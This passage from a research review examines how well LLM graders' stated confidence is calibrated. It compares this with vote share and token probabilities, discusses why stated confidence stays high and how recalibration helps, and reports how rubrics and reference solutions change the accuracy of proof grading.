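That is still a large error, since a constant confidence of 74%, the models' average accuracy, would have had an error near zero. The Brier score gives a fairer comparison because it reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right grade counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. On SciEntsBank, large models' stated confidence scored 0.183, while a constant equal to their 78.3% accuracy would have scored 0.170. The constant also scores better in the other five rows. Of the four large models,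 only GPT-OSS-120B did better than a constant, on two of the three datasets and by no more than about 0.005.

Stated confidence was also weak at ranking correct grades above incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A teacher who tolerated a 10% error rate could have accepted between 0.5% and 31% of the grades.

Better calibration did not guarantee higher coverage. GPT-OSS-120B was the best-calibrated model, with an average calibration error of 0.100, but its coverage on SciEntsBank was only about 20%, below the large models' average of 31%. At a stricter 5% error rate, its coverage was 11.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 19.5% despite worse calibration and a lower AUROC. Varying how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned before answering changed its calibration error by at most 0.009.

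Among large models, token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on RiceChem and SciEntsBank, but lower coverage on both. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct grades above wrong ones across all the grades, whereas coverage depends on how many errors are among the most confident grades. A method that ranks the doubtful grades well can therefore have a high AUROC but low coverage if too many of its most confident grades are wrong.

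### Does the 1–10 scale explain the advantage?

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues converted each report c on the 1–10 scale to a confidence of (c − 1)/9, so a 9 counted as 0.889 instead of 0.9, and a 7 as 0.667 instead of 0.7. Lowering every figure except 10 in this way makes an overconfident grader look better calibrated.

The published results allow an estimate of how much it helped. If a grader is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For stated confidence, the sum is 0.741 + 0.166, or about 0.91. For vote share, it is 0.97, which matches the average calculated directly from the votes (89.5% of the grades were unanimous, 6.1% had four votes out of five in agreement, and 4.5% had three).

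An average confidence of 0.91 corresponds to an average reported value of about 9.2. Dividing that value by 10 would give 0.92, so the conversion lowered the figures by about 0.01 on average. This accounts for at most about a seventh of the 0.063 advantage over vote share. The conversion did not affect AUROC or coverage because it keeps the figures in the same order.

Stated confidence therefore did better mainly because near-certainty was usually less common in the models' stated confidence than in their votes. The coarse scale may also have contributed, in a way that can't be seen from this arithmetic. An answer that would have been 95% on a percentage scale had to be either a 9 or a 10, and a 9 counted as 89%. Asking the same models for percentages would settle whether the scale contributed.

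Stated confidence may also lose its advantage once a user corrects the figures. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, had GPT-OSS-20B grade SciEntsBank answers and used a tenth of the human labels to fit a correction for each source of confidence. They expressed every figure as the probability that the student's answer was correct. After correction, vote share had the lowest calibration error (0.029), followed by stated confidence (0.051) and token probability (0.096). This is consistent with the earlier results, because a correction removes most of the penalty for figures that are too high. Stated confidence is therefore the better choice mainly for users who have no human marks to correct it with.

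### Why calibration looks worse in other studies

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) report much larger errors in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had 14 models compare 350 pairs of responses from the benchmark JudgeBench and state their confidence from 0 to 100. In each pair, one response is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
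|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.774 | 0.118 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.769 | 0.121 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.643 | 0.180 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.631 | 0.264 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.393 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.203 | 0.742 | 0.95 |

The last column is an upper limit on the model's average confidence, and it equals that average if the model is overconfident in every bin. For 13 of the 14 models, it falls between 0.82 and 0.95. The same sum was 0.91 for the student answers, so the models probably stated about the same confidence in both studies. The calibration errors on JudgeBench were larger mostly because the models were wrong more often. So comparing two graders' calibration errors on different tasks may show little beyond which task was harder.

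The largest errors are hard to interpret. Guessing between two responses should be right half the time, but four models were right only 20% to 42% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this, but the scoring may have counted unusable replies as wrong.

Stated confidence was again often the best-calibrated source. It had a lower error than the share of ten votes for nine of the 14 models, and a lower error than token probability for six of the eight models that had both. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also found stated probabilities more accurate than token probabilities in a test on 490 pairs of responses. When the model stated an 80% to 100% chance that response A was better, those stated probabilities averaged 88%, and A won 76% of the time. Token probabilities in the same range averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time.

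In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined only one source of confidence, token probability. They had four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judge whether passages answered search queries. In 19% to 45% of yes-or-no judgments, the models called a passage relevant when human assessors had not, and in 2% to 11% they made the opposite mistake. Every model's average confidence exceeded 95% on right and wrong judgments alike.

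In a pairwise version, the models were given each pair of passages in both orders. They often changed their preference when the order changed, so at least one of the two judgments was wrong. In about three quarters of these cases, their confidence was above 0.95 both times.

Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidence is not a useful sign of reliability. Their averages show that the probabilities are badly calibrated, but are weaker evidence of how well the probabilities rank right grades above wrong ones. If every right grade had a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the averages would be almost identical and the AUROC would be a perfect 1. The large models' token probabilities on student answers were very high but still had some ranking value, with an AUROC of up to 0.66.

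Stated confidence can also be almost the same for right and wrong choices. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 mostly small models write two solutions to each problem, pick the better one and state their confidence. Average confidence was 0.005 higher on right choices than on wrong ones, and in 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset it was lower. These results are worse than those for student answers, though the models were judging their own work, and other language models decided which choices were right.

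Woo and colleagues also warn that an overall calibration error can hide problems in part of the material. Suppose a grader always states 90% confidence, but grades every algebra answer correctly and only 80% of the geometry answers correctly. If the two subjects are equally common, its overall calibration error is zero, even though it is underconfident on algebra and overconfident on geometry.

### A proposed fix that combines several judges

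In Tian and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Fuser method, several models judge each pair, and another model uses their verdicts, explanations and confidence figures to produce a final verdict with its own confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the final judge, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and calibration error fell from 0.118 to 0.064. A simple majority vote among the models had an accuracy of 80.0% and a calibration error of 0.108.

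The result depends on which model is the fuser. GPT-4o was no more accurate as a fuser than alone, and its calibration error rose from 0.393 to 0.441. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got worse on both measures as a fuser. But when the researchers ran DeepSeek alone ten times and took the majority verdict, it reached 85.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.072. Its accuracy was within three pairs of the best fuser's, so a user with one strong model could try repeated runs before using a group of models.

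The paper also introduces the TH-Score, a measure of how many verdicts have confidence near the ends of the scale and how accurate those verdicts are. It suits users who want to act only on extreme confidence figures. However, the published scores are about half what the printed formula gives.

### A handful of values

Models also tend to repeat a few confidence figures. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label 872 film review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence as a percentage. It used only eight different percentages and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. Across four text classification tasks, its five most common figures made up 92% of its confidence reports on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's top five made up 96%. The tasks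 did not include grading student work, but the 1–10 confidence reports used in that setting are also limited to a few values by design.

With so few confidence values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, after the least confident 23.6% of labels were rejected, the remaining labels were 97.9% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% of labels.

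Ties can also change which method appears best. Researchers often compare methods by plotting the accuracy of the accepted grades against the share rejected and measuring the area under the curve. Suppose two methods each grade 100 answers and get 75 grades right. The first uses a few votes per answer, which are unanimous on 90 answers (72 graded correctly) and split on 10 (3 graded correctly). The second gives five levels of confidence, with 20 answers at each level, of which 19, 17, 15, 13 and 11 are graded correctly.

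| | Votes | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Area with straight lines between points | 0.888 | 0.875 |
| Area with steps | 0.795 | 0.850 |
| Coverage at 10% error | 0% | 40% |

By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything. The last real point for the votes is 80% accuracy with 10 answers rejected. A straight line between these points implies that rejecting 55 answers would give 90% accuracy, which is impossible because the user has no way to rank the 90 unanimous grades. If the curve is drawn in steps instead, accuracy stays at 80% until the next threshold, and the five-level method scores higher.

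Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. The share of four votes ranked first of five methods when the area was calculated with straight lines (0.808) and last when it was calculated with steps (0.683). Token probabilities, which had almost no ties, scored 0.723 both ways.

Ties may also have distorted the coverage figures for student answers. Nearly nine in ten five-vote results were unanimous, so a threshold on vote share should accept either most of the grades or none. Coverage of 0.1% to 0.4% is too small to come from a real threshold, so the software probably accepted part of a tied group. If it treated ties the same way elsewhere, the coverage of stated confidence is also too high.

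Where token probabilities are available, a user can break the ties by averaging over the digits the model might have written, much as an expected score does for grades. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this gave hundreds or thousands of different values instead of about ten, and that reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews then required rejecting 28.1% of the labels. The area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but the finer figures were just as overconfident, with calibration error barely changing from 0.235 to 0.234.

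### What a user can do with a reported 95%

The same stated confidence corresponds to very different accuracy in different models. Tian and colleagues report the accuracy of verdicts whose confidence was within five points of either end of the scale, presumably mostly the top end. These made up 37% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's verdicts, and all of them were right. They made up 22% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts, and 52% of them were right.

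A teacher therefore shouldn't read "95%" as a 95% chance that the grade is right, or use it to estimate how many grades in a class are wrong. A grader that writes "95%" is also not necessarily better than one that writes "85%". It is safer to check how often the grades labelled "95%" are right for a particular grader and exam. Suppose an expert marks 200 answers, and the grader wrote "95%" beside 120 of them. If 102 of those 120 grades are right, a "95%" from this grader on this exam means about an 85% chance of a correct grade, with a margin of error of about six points.

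Suppose also that 48 of the 80 less confident grades are right. A teacher with limited time should re-mark these 80 first, because they make up 40% of the answers but contain 32 of the 50 errors. The other 18 errors are all among the grades with a stated confidence of 95%, so the teacher still needs to check that group if grades matter to individual students.

Corrections to stated confidence should be fitted on the same kind of task. Afrin and Shihab collected stated probabilities from language-model judges on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarization and programming. In their main tests, a correction fitted on one task made the probabilities worse on another in 34% of cases. A simpler correction, fitted on just 16 labeled answers from the new task, made them worse in 9%. The simpler correction lowers or raises all the probabilities by the same rule, for example by taking the square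 root of the odds, which turns 95% into 81%. With this correction, the average calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.25, while the AUROC stayed at 0.61.

Accepting a larger share of grades requires better information about which ones are wrong. Cong and colleagues trained a classifier on human labels to combine all three sources of confidence with the length of the answer and how consistently people had marked similar answers. Accepting only the 60% of decisions it was most confident about raised accuracy from 70% to about 90%. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) combined corrected confidence with a grader that learned from teachers' changes. It automated 35% to 65% of short answers while keeping a weighted kappa of at least 0.80. Both systems needed human marks, which aren't required when using stated confidence alone.

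Asking a second model to confirm confident grades offers limited protection, because it may repeat the first model's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Its confidence helped identify errors on six of seven sets of graded material. But when three language models judged the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

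## Why stated confidence stays high, and what lowers it

Stated confidence is too high, and it is almost as high for wrong grades as for right ones. A remedy can fix the first problem without affecting the second. For example, subtracting the same amount from every confidence figure can reduce the calibration error, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the new figures are no more useful to a teacher deciding which grades to check.

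Most research on why stated confidence stays high concerns models that answer questions. The findings may also apply to graders, since a grade is a kind of answer, but the experiments below did not involve grading except where noted.

### Training that rewards confident wording

A language model could learn to sound confident in either of two stages of training. It first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train this "base model" further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer.

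Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their base versions by asking for a confidence percentage for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The calibration error averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the finished models in their usual chat format. So stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before the later training, which made it worse. The base models' poor calibration fits the idea that models imitate confident human writing, but base models are also bad at following requests, so some of their percentages may be close to meaningless. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct test that compares the influence of training texts about the question's subject with that of texts that merely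 express confidence.

The evidence about preference training is stronger. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same response with either a high or a low confidence score attached. All of them tended to rate the high-confidence version higher, though to different degrees. A model trained on such rewards would learn to state high confidence regardless of its accuracy. This could also make stated confidence less useful for ranking answers, because scores near 100% have little room to differ.

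### Tests that reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing always beats saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost three points, the average would be p − 3(1 − p), and guessing would score better only when p was above 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

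This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains their high stated confidence less well. A test that ignores stated confidence doesn't reward a model for writing 95% rather than 60%. Developers could reward accurate confidence figures, for example by subtracting the figure's squared error from the model's score. If a model states confidence c and its answer is correct with probability p, its average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p.

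### A figure written after the verdict

A grader usually states its confidence after its grade, so its confidence depends on a grade it has already written. To test whether confidence also depends on who gave an answer, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B, and was 11 points for GPT-5.2.

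The wording differed slightly between the two prompts ("your answer" and "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap. The researchers also inserted all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. With so many wrong answers, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration, so the improvement does not show that right answers became easier to tell from wrong ones.

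Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model works out the confidence it states. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they found a confidence signal in the model's internal activity at the line break after an answer, before the model reached the point where it had to state its confidence. When they replaced that activity with activity from a question on which the model was less confident, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

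They also blocked the flow of information inside the model. With a short prompt, blocking the final position's access to the question and answer changed the figure about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed the figure about 21% of the time. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal could travel through the extra words.

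The model's stated confidence therefore seems to be largely a stored impression of the answer, and asking "how sure are you?" does not by itself make the model check its work. The impression contains more than token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity at the line break explained 38%.

### The components that raise the figure

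In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that raise its confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions (PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen). Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

The researchers measured the model's leaning toward high confidence as the average logit of six high ratings (70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (0 to 30). They then replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct ones and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the measure. In these cases, the model was confident in its own wrong answer and less confident in the correct one.

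The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. For every connection between two components, the method multiplied the change in the signal it carried by the sensitivity of the confidence measure to that signal. It then added up these products to give each component a score.

Confidence depended on a small part of the network. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency toward high confidence. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components for PopQA were also in its top ten for both other datasets.

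The researchers then used two methods to change the activity of the top ten components while the model was rating its answer. Ablation replaced their activity with its average over the prompts with substituted answers. Steering subtracted part of the average difference in activity between the original and substituted prompts. The table shows the calibration error, with Platt scaling in the last column. Platt scaling leaves the model unchanged and converts its stated confidence with a formula fitted to labeled answers.

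| Model and dataset | Before | Ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
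| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.155 | 0.068 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 | – |

Steering helped in every case, but the best strength was chosen after seeing the results, which overstates the benefit. Even so, Platt scaling had a lower error than steering in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues present their method as evidence about the mechanism, not as a better way to calibrate.

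The results don't include AUROC, but strong steering seems to have lowered stated confidence partly by making it less informative. For Llama on PopQA, the steering strength with the lowest calibration error (0.020) had a Brier score of 0.161. Slightly weaker steering had a higher calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The Brier score also reflects ranking, so the stronger setting probably erased some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

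In a further test on Qwen, the correct answer lowered the confidence measure by 8.5, a different wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. The components that raise confidence therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, not whether it is true. But the researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the top ten components were all different, so another part of the model may respond to correctness. Three of the top ten components that raise confidence were also among the top ten that retrieve the fact.

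### Does the model know more than it states?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted its stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). They conclude that the model has the information it needs but does not use it when stating confidence.

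Even when two probes' directions are at right angles, the quantities they measure can be related. The probes can read different parts of a model's activity that tend to change together.

Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship became strongly negative when one prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence figure. They suggest that reasoning interferes with self-assessment and recommend asking for the two in separate calls. However, their printed prompt asks for the confidence figure first, so the model gave it before reasoning about the problem. The result is therefore weak evidence about a grader that writes its reasons, then a grade, then its confidence.

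The internal signal's advantage over stated confidence varies by model and task. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and stated confidence ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093. The forecasting model's internal state therefore contained little extra information about which forecasts were wrong, and its high stated confidence was too high.

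### Training a small model to state its own consistency

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to make the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B more informative. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli preregistered the experiment, publishing the method and the criteria for success in advance.

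The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. The number of correct answers to a question set the model's target confidence for it, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, training used only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was correct. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, the model still almost always stated high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. These results met the published criteria for stopping.

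Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled confidence figures reached only 0.501, so the gain came from the figures rather than the extra training. The model now wrote either 5% or 95% beside almost every answer. Answers labeled 5% were right 22% of the time and those labeled 95% were right 77% of the time, so the figures were informative but still badly calibrated. Replacing them with 22% and 77% would correct the calibration without changing the ranking.

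The training lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell just as far in the failed version, so the wrong answers in the second training set probably did not cause the drop. The training also helped less on MMLU, which was not in the training data. The AUROC there rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

Cacioli calls the training signal self-consistency, but it counts how many answers are correct rather than how many match, so it requires an answer key. This helps explain why the count predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A user without the key could not expect a vote among ten answers to predict correctness that well. The rescue used one small model and still needs to be repeated in a preregistered study.

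### Changing how the prompt asks

A prompt can ask for several possible grades with probabilities that add up to 100%. For the ice answer, the model might then give only 55% to a 2, with 35% to a 1 and 10% to a 3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that without such a limit, the average total across four options, only one of them correct, ranged from about 135% to 315%.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement was before and after new information, and compared single probability estimates with sets of five weighted estimates. Asking for five reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in all 15 configurations, by 7 to 39 percentage points, but the estimates often changed less after the new information. The statements had no known true probability, so the more moderate estimates were not necessarily more accurate. In earlier question-answering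 research that Jhang reviews, asking for several candidate answers improved calibration on some datasets and worsened it on others.

The closest evidence from grading comes from pairwise judgments. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities but still unreliable in the middle of the range. Among comparisons where the stated chance that response A was better averaged 69%, A won only 46% of the time.

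Another option is to ask for confidence in a separate call. The findings of Kumaran and colleagues suggest that repeating the same text in a new call would change little, because the model would form the same impression of the answer. Based on results for question answering, stated confidence would probably fall if the new prompt presented the grade differently, for example as another marker's, and left out the original reasons. Nobody has shown that confidence would fall more for wrong grades than for right ones.

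Software can also calculate confidence from the grader's reasoning instead of asking the grader for a figure. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) divided judges' evaluations into smaller checks, measured, among other things, whether those checks agreed with the verdict, and combined these signals using a formula fitted to labeled examples. On three benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini. These results come from actual judging and show that confidence got better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, which lowering the stated percentage alone would not achieve.

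### Arguing for the opposite grade

A prompt can ask the grader to make the best case for a different grade before stating its confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and repeatedly stated their chance of winning. Their confidence usually rose by 10 to 11 points during a debate. When they were prompted to consider why their opponent could win, their confidence still rose, but by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%.

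Counterarguments can also make correct verdicts wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged judges with a model-written argument for the opposite verdict, and the verdicts that changed went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. Part of this imbalance may arise because the judges had more right verdicts to change. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 cases and changes a quarter of its verdicts regardless of correctness, it gets 20 right verdicts wrong and corrects 5 wrong ones. A change should lower confidence in the original verdict only if wrong verdicts change at a higher rate than right ones. If they do, a teacher can treat a changed grade as a reason to re-mark the answer, without accepting the new grade.

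Other judges barely respond to opposing evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and could say that the evidence was mixed. When they wrongly took a side, most judges had usually listed the opposing evidence themselves, though two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. Making a grader write a counterargument therefore doesn't ensure that it will give the argument any weight.

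### Recalibrating on human-graded answers

The most dependable way to correct the level of the figures is to compare them with human grades. This changes only the confidence, not the scores. Platt scaling works with log-odds, which are ln(c / (1 − c)) for a confidence of c:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The software chooses a and b to fit the graded answers. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, 95% confidence becomes 73% and 85% becomes 59%. Temperature scaling is the same formula without b. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which is more flexible but can map different confidences to the same value. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most on mathematics questions, while Platt scaling did better in all four comparisons by Zhao and colleagues.

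Ungraded answers cannot replace the human grades. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks that have the same answers and the same stated confidence, but the judge is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Any method that lacks human grades must give both tasks the same corrected figure, so it is wrong by at least 25 points on one of them.

The finding that corrections transfer poorly between tasks also held for a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt scaling fitted on a different task worsened the judge's Brier score by 0.052 on average. Fitting it on 16 answers from the new task improved the score by 0.052 and did not worsen it in any comparison. These tests used automatic labels, mostly for tasks with checkable answers, so essay grading may need more examples.

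Correcting a model's confidence can do harm if the correction was chosen using poor labels. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), researchers chose corrections for question-answering models using labels that counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. They then checked 141 answers against human labels. At a threshold of 80% confidence, using the corrected figures meant accepting 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejecting only about 8 more wrong ones. The exact-match labels had marked too many good answers as wrong, so the correction lowered confidence too much.

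A user also has to choose a new threshold after recalibration. Afrin and Shihab kept accepting answers at 50% confidence or above after applying a correction fitted on other tasks. The share they accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions became worse overall by their measure. Raikote and colleagues avoided this problem in their short-answer grading system by choosing the threshold after temperature scaling. They tried different thresholds on a separate set of human-graded answers, then sent every grade with confidence below the chosen threshold to a teacher.

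## What rubrics, reference answers and graded examples change

Recalibration corrects a grader's confidence but not its grades. To improve the grades, a teacher can put more material in the prompt. For the ice question, a rubric sets out which facts earn points, and a reference answer supplies facts that the model may not know. A graded example, such as an earlier answer that used the word "lighter" and still got the point, shows how strictly the teacher marks. If the question is about a textbook passage, the grader needs the passage to check what the student wrote. The student's earlier answers, or the grades they received, may also explain an answer that looks wrong on its own.

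### Proofs graded with and without context

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, experts graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Six models graded the same proofs with a reference solution and a marking scheme (a rubric for that problem), with only one of these, and with neither. The table shows each model's average error in points, with its bias in parentheses. A positive bias means the model's grades were too high on average.

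| Grader | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.68 (+0.92) |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.71 (+1.03) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.11 (+1.50) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.91 (+1.57) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 (+0.73) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
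| GPT-4o | 2.20 (+1.82) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 3.00 (+2.61) |

Without context, every model graded too high. The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution, probably because a reference shows what a complete proof looks like but not how many points to give an incomplete one.

Five of the six models had a lower error with the marking scheme alone than with the marking scheme and a reference solution, although for three of them the difference was smaller than the margin of error. Adding the reference solution raised every model's grades, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This helped o3, which was too strict with the marking scheme alone, and mostly hurt models that were already too lenient. The reference solution also added little new information, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had written each marking scheme from the reference solutions.

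Without context, o3 overscored weak proofs, which deserved 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. It gave strong proofs, which deserved 5 to 7, 0.8 points less than it did with context. The lack of context therefore narrowed the gap between the scores of weak and strong proofs, and subtracting a constant from every grade would not fix that.

Without context, o3 gave 7 points to a flawed proof of a problem from the 2022 Putnam, a North American university competition, and called it "essentially correct". With context, it noticed that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. The researchers read the 20 proofs whose two grades differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

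Context also matters more when the grader can't solve the problem itself. Without context, o3 overscored by 1.4 points on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or less. In a separate test, two small models wrote the proofs, and about 70% of them deserved a 0. DeepSeek-R1's average error on these was 3.65 points without context and 0.75 with both kinds of material.

The paper's final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of material and takes the median score from five runs. When it chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, the experts' scores for its choices averaged 4.14 points. Always choosing the proof the experts scored highest would have averaged 4.62. A single o3 run chose notably worse proofs without context than with the marking scheme.

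### Does the rubric have to be the experts' own?

The experts had used the same marking schemes as the models, which may explain part of their agreement. To check this, the researchers kept the reference solution but replaced each marking scheme with a newly generated one. The average error of o3 rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with schemes generated by Gemini and to 1.20 with schemes o3 generated itself. With the reference solution alone, it was 1.33. The new schemes kept between a third and a half of the original scheme's benefit. A teacher who wants a model to match particular markers can give it the rubric they use.

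*RefGrader* found a larger benefit from rubrics that the model derived itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes several correct solutions to a problem from an online forum, groups them by approach, and finds the group most similar to the submitted proof. It then breaks that group's solution into main steps, divides seven points among them, and grades the proof. The table shows agreement with human grades as weighted kappa. The proofs came from MathArena, a site that publishes human-graded model solutions, and from the IMO Shortlist, a list of problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

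| Grading method | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One call without context | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Closest reference and derived rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Best variant of the derived rubric | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came with the rubric. Without context, the model almost never gave a grade below 3, so its grades could not distinguish a worthless proof from one that made some progress. The full workflow makes more calls, but averaging repeated single-call grades brought no consistent gain, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. Writing out the solution's main steps may itself have helped, since the experiment added this stage together with the rubric.

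### When a rubric makes a grader too generous

Ospanov and colleagues found that context can also make grading worse. They compared grading with a reference solution and marking scheme to grading with neither. In their 48 proofs with planted errors, logical gaps made up 35% of the error labels and misapplied theorems 23%, followed by conceptual errors, calculation errors and incomplete justifications.

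Each model graded every proof 16 times, and its most common grade counted as its final grade. The table shows eight of the 13 model versions that graded in both settings.

| Grader | Kappa: blind | Kappa: full | Bias: blind | Bias: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
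| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.13 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
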